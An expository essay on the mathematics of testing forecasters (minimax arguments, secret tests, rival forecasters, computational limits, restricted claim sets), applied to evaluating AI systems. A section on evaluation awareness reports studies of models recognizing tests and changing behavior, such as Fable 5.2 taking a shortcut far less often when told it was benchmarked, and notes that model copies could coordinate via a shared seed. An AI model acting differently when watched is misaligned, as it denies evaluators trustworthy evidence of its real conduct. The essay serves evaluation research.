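Suppose it snows on 1 in 10,000 test drives and on half of the owner's drives, and that an unsafe car always fails in snow while a safe one never does. In 1,000 test drives, there is a 90% chance of no snow, and without snow the two cars behave identically. The true risks of failure on the owner's drives are 0% for the safe car and 50% for the unsafe one, so by the bound, the tester's estimate will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the cars.

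A tester who suspects that snow matters can test the car in snow, so Srivastava gives a separate bound for testers who choose each input in light of earlier results. It assumes the signs are scattered at random among the possible inputs, so no search strategy beats chance. But scattered signs are as rare in deployment as in tests, so the guaranteed error is much smaller, about 0.002 percentage points with the same ε and m. To show that a tester who chooses her inputs can miss a large risk, Srivastava has to assume that whoever supplies the deployment inputs holds a cryptographic secret that she lacks. These worst-case bounds rule out a guarantee based on outputs alone, but they don't show how often real systems come close to the limit.

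### Whether models recognize tests

Much therefore depends on how well current models can tell tests from deployment, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. The top scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

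These scores set a minimum for d, the allowance for imperfect simulations in the cap on a harmful policy's chance of passing. A score of 76% requires a d of at least 31%, and a score of 89% requires at least 53%. With d that large, the cap is useless against any system whose harm rate is lower than d. But these figures apply to a mixture of 13 benchmarks, and a tester who builds one realistic simulation may do better. Its realism may still be limited. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not perform yet, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

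Developers often look instead at how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, which is easier to measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate between safety tests and real traffic. The language model Beam mentioned testing about as often in both, outside the tests for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The report adds that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that the model is unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that caution, since every model in the study kept an internal distinction between tests and deployment in at least some of its layers.

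A model may recognize a test and still behave the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, separates detecting a test from changing safety behavior and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which they mean. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 combine the two. A review of the model's internal states found that in 43% of audit transcripts, it treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The shares for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

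Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher using the name peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, but a change as large as Fable 5.2's would make misconduct much harder to catch. A system that misbehaves 34% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting through ten independent trials without misbehaving, while one that misbehaves 7% of the time has a 48% chance.

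Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long agent tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For these models, calculating (1 − p)ⁿ with the rate from real use would understate the chance of catching misconduct in a test, and a failed test might be weak evidence of how the model behaves in deployment.

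A tester who cannot rule out either pattern has to narrow her claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a procedure for this, because results from a recognizable test can still support some claims but not others. She can also collect data where recognition does not matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests. If the coding assistant always passes the test and then defects in 5% of real uses, a monitor that recognized security holes would find the first one within about 20 uses on average.

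## Secret tests, competing forecasters and limited computing power

The theorem for finite tests assumes that the forecaster knows the test before announcing a claim, has no rivals, and can carry out any computation, however long. Dropping any one of these assumptions gives the tester back some power.

### Secret tests

Suppose the tester writes down several truth-accepting tests, publishes the odds of using each one, and draws one in secret. Olszewski and Sandroni show that this does not help her. Each test accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε, so a randomly drawn one does too. Announcing the true distribution is still a good reply, so the minimax argument still works if the average over her tests replaces the single test. The forecaster can again pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as desired, no matter what weather occurs.

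The result changes if the forecaster cannot anticipate the tester's odds of choosing each test. Olszewski and Sandroni's example uses two days of weather and ε = 5/8, so an honest expert may fail with probability up to 5/8. A forecaster who knows the test, or the odds of each test, can guarantee about a 3/8 chance of passing.

Now suppose the tester knows how the forecaster will randomize. She considers four tests, each with a different target history. If the target does not occur, every claim passes. If it does occur, a claim passes only if it gave the target a probability of at least 5/8. All four tests are truth-accepting, because a true claim either gives the target at least 5/8 and never fails, or gives it less and fails with probability below 5/8. No claim can give at least 5/8 to two histories, so for at least one of the four targets, the forecaster has at most a 1/4 chance of drawing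 a claim that passes if the target occurs. The tester uses the test with that target.

If both sides choose at the same time, the game has no equilibrium, because the forecaster's best reply secures about 3/8, while the tester's best reply allows the forecaster at most 2/8.

The table shows why drawing a test at random does not help her. The forecaster picks one of the four histories at random and declares it certain. Each cell gives the forecaster's chance of passing if a given history occurs.

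| Test | Rain, rain | Rain, dry | Dry, rain | Dry, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target is rain, rain | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target is rain, dry | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Target is dry, rain | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Target is dry, dry | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| One of the four, drawn with equal odds | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Each test has a worst case of 25%, but the worst cases occur in different histories, so choosing a test at random averages them out. The tester's power comes from surprise, and the coin flip adds nothing to it. Randomizing the number of conduct tests is different because it keeps an AI from knowing when its actions have real effects.

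Keeping the test secret matters much more with more days and a more ordinary error rate. Over ten days with ε = 5%, the tester can target one of the 1,024 histories and require a claim to give it a probability of at least 5%. A claim can give that much probability to at most 20 histories. So however the forecaster randomizes, there is some target history whose occurrence would leave the forecaster with at most a 20 in 1,024 chance of passing, or about 2%. A forecaster who knew the test could guarantee a 95% chance of passing.

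However, these tests reject only on the target history, so the forecaster is unlikely to fail unless the tester can guess the weather. A forecaster that doesn't know the test is no longer guaranteed to pass, but may still be likely to.

Secrecy also puts honest experts at risk. A dishonest tester could wait for the data and then name the observed history as her target. If the weather were ten fair coin flips, she could reject every expert who said so. A tester who keeps her test secret should therefore deposit a sealed copy before the first day.

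Olszewski and Sandroni find that, with unlimited data, the usefulness of a secret draw depends on what is allowed to influence the worst case. In their example, the tester privately draws an endless sequence of wet and dry days, for instance by flipping a coin. Her benchmark gives positive probability to every sequence that matches hers from some day on. She rejects a claim if the ratio of the benchmark's probability for the record to the claim's probability grows without bound. A forecaster who says 50% every day therefore fails if the weather matches the tester's sequence from some day on.

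However the forecaster randomizes, the tester will almost certainly draw a test that the forecaster would fail on some weather. But the forecaster can randomize so that failure is unlikely on any weather that does not depend on the tester's draw. Olszewski and Sandroni give more weight to the second result. A forecaster who knows the odds for both random choices is uncertain only about the weather, so even a very pessimistic forecaster would accept a contract with a penalty for failing.

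No forecaster can pass every test of this kind at once, so keeping the test secret helps the tester. Secrecy helps less if the forecaster is good at predicting which test the tester will choose. A very capable system that can infer the likely test from the tester's earlier work does not need to know anything about the weather to pass.

### Competing forecasters

A tester who knows nothing about the weather can also compare two forecasters. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that if one forecaster knows the true distribution, a simple test can identify which one. The test achieves any desired precision within a fixed time and uses only the forecasts actually made.

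In a simple comparison of this kind, the tester keeps running odds on which forecaster is informed. The odds start even, and each day the tester multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened. Suppose the true chance of rain is always 70%, and the informed forecaster says 70% while the other says 50%. The tester then multiplies the odds in favor of the informed forecaster by 1.4 after a wet day and by 0.6 after a dry day. At the average rate of growth, the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 36 days. If the true chance is 52% and the informed forecaster says so, this takes about 3,700 days. The chance that the odds ever reach 20 to 1 against the informed forecaster is at most 5%.

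An ignorant forecaster can do as well as an informed one only by making similar forecasts. That requires predicting what the informed forecaster will say, as Stewart (2009) explains in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, and randomizing does not help with this.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace the difference to a step in the minimax argument. Suppose a coin flip each morning sets the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. A forecaster who knows only this can announce 50% every day. That is the correct probability given the past record, so a truth-accepting test for a single forecaster has to accept it. In the same way, nature's mixtures in the proof were distributions that a forecaster could announce. But a rival who sees the coin each morning pulls ahead of the 50% forecaster by a factor of 20 in about eight days.

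*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) makes a similar comparison with a test that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated conditional on what the others predicted. The 50% forecaster is calibrated overall, but not on the days when the rival says 90%, because it rains on about 90% of those days. A forecaster who knows the true distribution passes no matter what the others do.

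Feinberg and Stewart's test relies on an informed forecaster to expose an ignorant one. Two ignorant forecasters could share their random numbers and follow the same ledger procedure for calibration, so that they always made the same forecast. The running odds would then stay even, the test would reduce to an ordinary calibration test, and both would pass. Two copies of one AI model could coordinate this way by using the same random seed. If two ignorant forecasters do not coordinate, one may win the comparison without knowing anything. This is a problem for testing a system presented as better informed than anyone else, because the tester may have no informed rival to compare it with.

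### A tester with forecasts of her own

Stewart's solution is to let the tester act as the rival. She starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible distributions of the weather, and updates it every day to produce her own forecasts. A forecaster passes on two conditions:

- The forecaster's predictions eventually give the record a higher probability than hers do, and the lead lasts.
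- The sum of the squared differences between the two sets of forecasts grows without limit.

Without the second condition, a forecaster could make different forecasts until a lucky streak produced a lead, and then copy the tester forever.

Under the tester's prior, an ignorant forecaster has zero probability of passing, however it randomizes and even if it knows the prior. The tester's own forecasts are the best anyone can make with only her information, so a forecaster who keeps departing from them without knowing more will predict less accurately than she does. An informed forecaster fails only if the tester's forecasts approach the true chances quickly, in which case she has little need of an expert.

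In one of Stewart's examples, the chance of rain is the same every day, and the tester initially considers all values from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n wet days out of t, she forecasts a chance of (n + 1)/(t + 2) for the next day. She eventually learns the true chance, but slowly enough for the test to work. If 70 of the first 100 days are wet, an expert who always said 70% assigned the observed sequence of wet and dry days about 9 times the probability that she did. If 7,000 of the first 10,000 are wet, the ratio is about 87.

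The earlier theorems cover only tests that accept the truth under every distribution, which this test does not do. Stewart argues that requiring acceptance under every distribution makes sense only for a tester who is extremely averse to uncertainty. The distributions under which an informed expert might fail form a topologically small set, though such a set is not necessarily improbable.

Under some priors, no test can reliably screen out ignorant forecasters. If the tester thinks each of two distributions has a 1/2 probability of being the true one, an ignorant forecaster can pick one and pass about half the time. More generally, *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) finds that when forecasters are strategic, testers can reject opinions only in settings where the data would bring Bayesian observers to agree.

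Stewart's test also needs an unlimited record, and its guarantee depends on how good the tester's prior is. A very capable system might have a better prior than she does, perhaps because it has learned more meteorology. It could then beat her forecasts without knowing the true distribution. It would have useful knowledge, but less than the test is supposed to certify.

### Limits on computing power

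The minimax theorem guarantees that a forecaster has a suitable way to randomize, but finding it may take too long. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that a test can defeat any forecaster with a time limit if the test may run somewhat longer. To build the test, they follow the forecaster's calculations and, each day, choose the weather that the forecaster considers less likely. After five days, a forecaster who does not randomize has given this sequence a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3%. The test rejects a claim only if that sequence occurs and the claim gave it a probability of less than, say, 5%. They extend the argument to forecasters who randomize, and to a single test that defeats all forecasters within the time limit.

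A quick test can also be very hard to manipulate. In Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test, the tester reads the wet and dry days as binary digits. The first part of the record encodes a number, and the rest may encode its prime factors, such as 8,051 followed by 97 and 83. She rejects a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below ε. A number has only one prime factorization, so she rejects a true claim with probability at most ε.

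An ignorant forecaster who can pass the test on every history must therefore give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could use such a forecaster to factor numbers by entering a number, drawing digits according to the forecasts, and multiplying to check the result. If ε is 5%, 59 attempts would find the factors with probability 95%. Common encryption methods depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so Fortnow and Vohra conclude that such a forecaster would need an implausible amount of computing power.

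Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and AI has recently helped set new factoring records. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explains why the much larger RSA-2048 is still out of reach for ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes unconfirmed rumors of a much faster method. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, cites an MIT cryptographer who says an unreleased cryptography result from Anthropic is no threat to today's encryption.

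A fast factoring method would defeat the factoring test, but Fortnow and Vohra also describe a harder test. Its record encodes a conversation in which a prover answers random challenges from a verifier, and the forecaster has to predict the answers that would convince the verifier. An ignorant forecaster who could always pass could solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

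Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs let nature use complicated distributions. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, instead consider weather generated by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They show that for every polynomial-time test that accepts informed forecasters, some ignorant polynomial-time forecaster then passes with high probability, though it may need more time than the test does. Limited computing power therefore protects the tester only if the data are hard to generate or the forecaster has less time than this strategy requires.

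Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, drop the time limits and require only that some computer program could carry out the forecaster's strategy. They construct a computable, truth-accepting test that no such strategy can manipulate. The test goes through a list of all possible programs and, for each one that is a forecasting strategy, finds a sequence of wet and dry days that the program's forecasts would make very unlikely. If that sequence occurs, the test rejects any forecaster who gave it too little probability. With ε at 5%, the test allows up to a 2.5% chance of false rejection for the first program, 1.25% for the second, and so on, for a total of 5%.

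Hu and Shmaya's result covers any AI system that runs on an ordinary computer, however capable. But there is no fixed time by which every such system must fail the test. In their construction, the sequence on which the m-th program fails is more than m days long. There are about a million strings of 20 binary digits, so if programs are listed from shortest to longest, a longer program could go a million days, or nearly 3,000 years, without failing.

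If the test has a deadline, a program can find a winning strategy by checking a finite list of candidates, but the list may be far too long to search. With ten days and eleven permitted forecasts, there are more than 10¹⁰⁶⁵ plans even without randomizing. A forecaster may still find a shortcut, like the ledger procedure for calibration, and a very capable one may find shortcuts that the tester has not thought of. Hu and Shmaya also show that a forecaster could manipulate every computable test if it could determine whether any given program ever stops, which no computer program can do in all cases.

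Murty, Paradise and Sharma apply a similar idea to language models in *Pseudointelligence* (2023). They propose that a claim about a model's abilities should specify the evaluator that failed to tell the model apart from a real example of the ability. They also argue that developers who spend more on models should spend more on evaluation, though they do not prove how much more.

### Private benchmarks for AI

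AI evaluators often keep test questions private. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, analyzes the incentives this creates for developers. In the paper's model, an evaluator wants AI systems to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. A developer may know others, and trains whichever system has the highest expected published score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else.

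Suppose the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private pool. The developer then trains for the tasks it believes the pool might contain, including some the evaluator has never heard of. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to society is at most 4B times the total-variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If scores range from 0 to 1, a distance of 10% limits the loss to 0.4, but the bound guarantees nothing once the distance reaches 25%.

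The test again depends on the developer not knowing all the tasks in advance. If the developer knew the whole pool, drawing one task at random would create the same incentive as publishing the pool and averaging the scores.

Repeated testing gradually reveals the pool of tasks. Using more tasks per round makes scores less noisy but reveals the pool faster. With 400 possible tasks and eight new observations per round, Truong and colleagues' bound no longer guarantees anything by the seventeenth round, even if the developer's beliefs are perfect at the start. Evaluators can counter this by finding gaps in their coverage and adding tasks. In simulations based on a set of exam questions, the loss kept growing without these corrections, but rose and then fell when they were made. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks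 operate. They also warn that private benchmarks can be harder for the public to audit.

In this model, the developer acts strategically to get a high score, and the AI system has no aims of its own. The results therefore apply to developers who train for the test, but not to an AI system that behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. A private benchmark can hide the questions from the developer but not from the system, which has to read them to take the test.

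## Restricting which probabilistic claims are allowed

A tester can also limit which claims a forecaster may make. In the proof for finite tests, the forecaster can answer any mixture that nature uses by announcing that mixture. If the set of permitted claims has gaps, the forecaster may not be allowed to announce it.

### Mutually exclusive claims

Suppose the tester permits only two claims about the next ten days. The wet claim is that each day has a 90% chance of rain, and the dry claim is that each day has a 10% chance. She accepts the wet claim if it rains on at least six days and the dry claim if it rains on at most four. Whichever claim is true, she accepts it 99.8% of the time.

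A forecaster who knows nothing and must choose between two claims will pick at least one of them with a probability of no more than 1/2, whatever method it uses. If that claim is true, the forecaster passes only about half the time. Olszewski and Sandroni give the exact limit as ½ + ½ε when no record can satisfy both claims. The ½ε term allows for a wrong claim that passes by luck.

The minimax argument fails when a coin flip chooses between the wet and dry distributions. Its premise is that some reply passes with high probability against this mixture, but each permitted claim passes only half the time. The restriction excludes the reply the argument needs, which is the mixture itself, a claim that the ten days are equally likely to be a wet spell or a dry spell.

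If the tester also permitted that claim, she would have to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε when it was true. Its chance of rejection would then be the average of its chances of rejection in the wet and dry climates, so neither of those could exceed 2ε. With ε at 0.2%, permitting this one claim would let anyone pass at least 99.6% of the time in either climate by announcing the mixture, without randomizing.

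If the tester permits only n mutually exclusive claims, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee at most a 1/n + ε chance of passing. Suppose she permits ten claims, each of which gives a single chance of rain that applies every day, from 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. She watches for 1,000 days and accepts a claim if the frequency of rain is less than five percentage points from the claimed chance. An honest expert passes at least 99.8% of the time, while an ignorant forecaster can guarantee only about a 10% chance of passing. The ledger procedure for calibration doesn't help the ignorant forecaster, because it changes its forecast from day to day and the permitted claims don't.

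### Excluding claims near 50/50

After 1,000 days, though, this tester can read the chance of rain from the record herself. Olszewski and Sandroni give a larger example in which the data do not reveal the true distribution, so an honest expert remains useful. Let pₜ be a claim's forecast for day t, given the weather so far. The tester permits the claim if, on every history to which it gives positive probability,

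$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left(p_t-\tfrac12\right)^2>\delta,$$

where m is the number of days and δ is some number below 1/4. With δ at 0.03, she permits a forecaster to say 30% or 70% every day, since the average is then 0.04. She also permits 50% on half the days and 0% or 100% on the others. She does not permit 60% every day, which gives 0.01.

She accepts a permitted claim if it gave the observed history at least K times as much probability as a fair coin did. This resembles the earlier benchmark test that a forecaster could pass by declaring one random history impossible. But that strategy requires a claim almost identical to the coin, and she now excludes such claims.

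An honest expert gains on the coin over time. On a day when the true chance of rain is p, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises on average by

$$p\ln(2p)+(1-p)\ln\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)\ \ge\ 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Over m days the expected gain is therefore more than 2δm, while the typical size of chance fluctuations grows only with the square root of m. If the weather really is a fair coin, the ratio falls for every permitted claim, by a similar inequality.

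For example, suppose K = 1 and a forecaster says 30% or 70% every day for 100 days. The claim passes if the outcome given a 70% chance occurs on at least 61 days. That happens about 98% of the time if the forecasts are correct and about 2% of the time if a fair coin determines the weather. With δ = 0.03, a standard bound on likelihood ratios shows that 200 days are enough to keep both kinds of error below 5% for every permitted claim.

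It follows that every way of randomizing fails somewhere:

1. If the weather were a fair coin, every permitted claim would pass with probability at most ε. The tester rejects all other claims outright.
2. A forecaster who drew a claim at random would therefore also pass with probability at most ε, on average over the coin's histories.
3. So there is at least one history on which this forecaster passes with probability at most ε.
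4. The tester permits the claim that this history is certain, because all its forecasts are 0% or 100%.
5. If that claim is true, the forecaster fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

Although no one is allowed to announce the fair coin, nature can reproduce it by choosing one of the 2ᵐ possible histories at random and making that history certain. The coin therefore has the same role as the mixture of wet and dry spells.

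This permitted set is also topologically large when m is large. For any claim, some permitted claim matches its early forecasts and later moves away from 50%.

### An exact condition

Pomatto identifies exactly which permitted sets give the tester this power. He calls a set testable if, for every ε above zero, some finite test accepts the true distribution with probability at least 1 − ε and leaves an ignorant forecaster unable to guarantee more than ε. A set Λ is testable exactly when, for every such ε, there is a mixture Q of its members with

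$$\|Q-P\|\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }P\text{ in }\Lambda.$$

The mixture may also include limits of permitted distributions. The bars denote total-variation distance. A distance close to 1 means some event is almost certain under P and almost impossible under Q. In the coin example, that event is the claim beating the coin.

To show that the condition is necessary, Pomatto uses Fan's minimax theorem, this time on the tester's side. If no way of randomizing guarantees passing with probability above ε, then by the theorem nature has a single mixture Q under which every claim passes with probability at most ε. Each permitted claim P passes with probability at least 1 − ε when it is true, so the probabilities of accepting P under P and under Q differ by at least 1 − 2ε.

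Pomatto also defines an index that measures how far a mixture can lie from the permitted set:

$$I(\Lambda)=\sup_{Q}\ \inf_{P\in\Lambda}\ \|Q-P\|,$$

where Q ranges over all mixtures of permitted distributions and their limits. The index is 0 for a convex and compact set, since every mixture is permitted, and it is 1 exactly when the set is testable. For n mutually exclusive claims, it is 1 − 1/n.

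For intermediate values of I(Λ), the reasoning in Pomatto's proof implies that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee passing any finite truth-accepting test with a probability as close as desired to 1 − ε − I(Λ). This probability is just under one half with two exclusive claims and just under one tenth with ten. Neither set is testable by this standard, because guessing remains too easy.

### Building the benchmark

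The test also uses the distant mixture, Q. Its forecasts are those of an imaginary Bayesian who starts with a prior over the permitted claims. A real forecaster passes if the permitted claim he announces gave the record a higher probability than Q did. In Stewart's test, the prior expresses the tester's beliefs. Here she need not believe the prior, and chooses it because the resulting forecasts differ so much from those of every permitted claim.

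For example, suppose she permits every claim with a constant daily chance of rain, from 0% to 100%, and her imaginary forecaster considers all these chances equally likely. Under Q, each number of wet days from 0 to n then has probability 1/(n + 1), so a claim passes if it gave the observed number of wet days a probability above 1/(n + 1).

Over 1,000 days, a claim of 50% passes if there are between 460 and 540 wet days. An expert who makes this claim truthfully passes about 99% of the time. But under Q, those 81 possible counts have a combined probability of only 8%, and no other claim has a wider passing range. So however a forecaster randomizes, there is some true chance of rain for which the forecaster passes at most 8% of the time. With a million days, this limit falls to about 0.4%.

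The tester doesn't need the whole claim in advance. One forecast a day is enough, because the probability a claim assigns to the whole record is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each day's weather. Pomatto shows that, for tests with a fixed deadline, a testable set of claims remains testable when the tester sees only these daily forecasts.

Even a forecaster with a rough idea of the climate may be unable to guarantee a good chance of passing. Suppose the forecaster knows that the chance of rain is between 65% and 75%. Over a million days, a claim of 70% passes only if the frequency of rain is within about 0.17 percentage points of 70%, so guessing within the known range guarantees less than a 4% chance of passing. Pomatto proves a general version for sets in which the prior covers every region and Q is at distance 1 from every permitted claim. For these sets, however good the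 forecaster's initial guess, some finite test makes the guaranteed chance of passing as small as the tester likes.

Pomatto shows that no other kind of test can do as well as a likelihood-ratio test with fewer observations. Among all tests with a given number of observations for each claim and a given minimum chance that an honest expert passes, some likelihood-ratio test gives the ignorant forecaster the lowest guaranteed chance of passing.

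The proof relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about choosing between two hypotheses, here the forecaster's claim P and the benchmark Q. Among tests that accept P with a given probability when P is true, a likelihood-ratio test accepts P least often when Q is true. The tester chooses as her benchmark the mixture that is hardest for the forecaster, and she may need a different threshold for each claim. The theorem holds for any permitted set, including those where even the best test is easy to pass. It guarantees that a best prior exists, but finding it requires minimizing over all possible priors, which may be difficult.

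### Convexity does not settle the question

A tester needs more than a permitted set that is not convex. Pomatto's counterexample is the earlier set of claims that put the first day's chance of rain either below 25% or above 75%, with no restriction on later days. A mixture of these claims can put the first day's chance at 50%, but raising that forecast to just over 75% and keeping every later forecast gives a permitted claim only about 0.25 away.

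No mixture is farther away than that, so the index is 1/4. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee a probability of nearly 75% − ε of passing any finite truth-accepting test. The set has a gap, but it is too small to help much.

A convex set of claims can also be testable. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a simple example, which one can picture as drawing one coin from a bag and flipping it every day to decide the weather. The bag contains coins with finitely many different biases, and a claim specifies those biases and their proportions. Mixing two claims amounts to combining two bags, and the combined bag still has finitely many biases, so the set is convex.

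The benchmark is again a forecaster who considers all biases from 0% to 100% equally likely. Each claim in the set assigns probability 1 to the event that the long-run frequency of rain equals one of the finitely many biases the claim lists. The benchmark assigns that event probability 0. The distance is therefore 1, and the set is testable.

Bags with more and more biases can approach the benchmark without reaching it, so the set is not compact. A forecaster could announce a bag with a thousand evenly spaced biases, which would look much like the benchmark over a short record. The tester would need a longer record to judge that claim, and a finite test allows this because its deadline can depend on the claim. If she also permitted the limits, the allowed claims would be the exchangeable distributions, which include the benchmark, and an ignorant forecaster could again pass any finite truth-accepting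 test.

Sandroni and Shmaya found that unlimited data reverse this result for exchangeable claims. With an infinite record, the tester can learn the coin's bias from the long-run frequency of rain, and the entire claimed distribution of biases from the forecaster's daily forecasts along that record. The tester can then compare the claimed distribution with the one bias that was drawn, using a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test for unlimited data.

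The tester needs both the restriction on claims and an infinite record. If the record is finite, an ignorant forecaster can still pass, even though the tester can estimate the bias as accurately as she likes. Shmaya had shown that an ignorant forecaster can also pass on an infinite record if the tester permits every claim and sees only daily forecasts.

### Common families of models

The table compares several permitted sets. The last column gives the reason that a finite test can or cannot work.

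| Permitted claims | Convex? | Testable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance of rain every day | No | Yes | A mixture of all chances is far from each one |
| Bags with finitely many biases | Yes | Yes | The same mixture is far from every finite bag |
| Exchangeable distributions | Yes | No | Every mixture is permitted |
| Markov processes | No | Yes | A mixture of all transition probabilities is far from each process |
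| All mixing processes | No | Yes | Mixtures can spread over many different long-run patterns |
| All claims close to a reference model | Yes | No | Every mixture stays close to the reference |
| First day below 25% or above 75% | No | No | Every mixture is within about 0.25 of a permitted claim |

In a Markov process, tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather. The benchmark treats all possible chances of rain after a wet day as equally likely, and does the same for dry days. Suppose a claim puts the chance of rain after a wet day at 80%. If rain keeps returning, the claim implies with certainty that rain will follow 80% of wet days in the long run. The benchmark assigns probability zero both to that exact frequency and to rain eventually stopping for good.

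Mixing processes are more general. The weather may depend on the past in complicated ways, but the influence of any finite record must fade over time. A mixture of two mixing processes is usually not mixing. For example, if a coin flip on day one sets the chance of rain at either 10% or 90% forever, the early weather helps predict the weather in every later year.

Pomatto's proof for these processes resembles the example with n exclusive claims. Suppose that for every n, the permitted set contains n mixing processes that disagree completely about the distant future. He divides the possible long-run patterns into n groups, one for each process, and uses an equal mixture of the n processes as the benchmark. Every mixing process gives each group a probability of zero or one, so any permitted claim gives one group probability one, while the benchmark gives that group 1/n. The distance between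 the claim and the benchmark is therefore at least 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

The condition about disagreement matters because a set of mixing processes that differ only in their forecasts for the first day is not testable. More generally, removing claims from a testable set can make it untestable, because this removes distributions under which an ignorant forecaster would fail. For example, a constant 10% chance and a constant 90% chance both belong to the testable set of Markov processes, but if the tester permits only those two, a forecaster who picks one at random passes half the time.

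Researchers often begin with a reference model and allow for small errors in it. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent measure these errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm, under the alternative model, of how much more probability it gives the data than the reference does. Suppose the tester permits the reference R and only claims whose divergence from R is at most α. Pomatto notes that every mixture Q of them also has a divergence of at most α, and therefore satisfies

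$$\|Q-R\|\ \le\ \sqrt{1-e^{-\alpha}}\ <\ 1.$$

With α at 0.1, the distance is at most 0.31. An ignorant forecaster who announces the reference therefore passes with probability at least 69% − ε, whichever permitted distribution is true. This restriction is tight for an unlimited record. If the reference always gives a probability of 50%, a claim can assign 60% on only four days before it uses nearly all of the allowance. A tester who is almost sure of her model already knows most of what an expert could tell her, and a forecaster can pass by repeating her model.

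### Claims that learn

A much larger testable set comes from the idea that a forecaster should eventually learn enough to make sharp predictions. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, describe uncertain processes as mixtures of simpler components. A component is learnable if a forecaster can approximate it by observing the process. It is sufficient for prediction if someone who already knew it would not predict better by observing the process. In the example of the bag, each component is a coin with a known bias.

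*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) shows that a finite test works for claims of this type. The expert has to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester then checks that prediction. For example, an expert who knows only that the coin came from a certain bag might ask for 1,000 days, then predict the frequency of rain over a later period. According to a talk announcement from the Technion (2007), the class includes exchangeable and Markov processes, and all the processes used in Bayesian statistics.

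An ignorant forecaster may fail if the weather changes after the date. However the forecaster randomizes over dates, there is some day by which the learning phase will almost certainly have ended. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% until that day, then changes permanently to another value. Someone who knows the true distribution can predict the new frequency from the start, but the ignorant forecaster can't infer it from earlier observations.

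This set is convex but not compact, like the set of finite bags. It is also an example of how a larger set can help the tester. The ignorant forecaster can pass a finite test if only exchangeable processes are possible, but the larger set includes changes in the weather that this forecaster is unprepared for.

Pomatto and colleagues trace the importance of learning to the axioms of probability. The swan test relied on one of these axioms, which forces the probability of a late first black swan toward zero. In his lecture slides, Pomatto describes this as a form of faith in induction. A forecaster who gives positive probability to all swans being white must become nearly certain of it after a long enough run of white swans.

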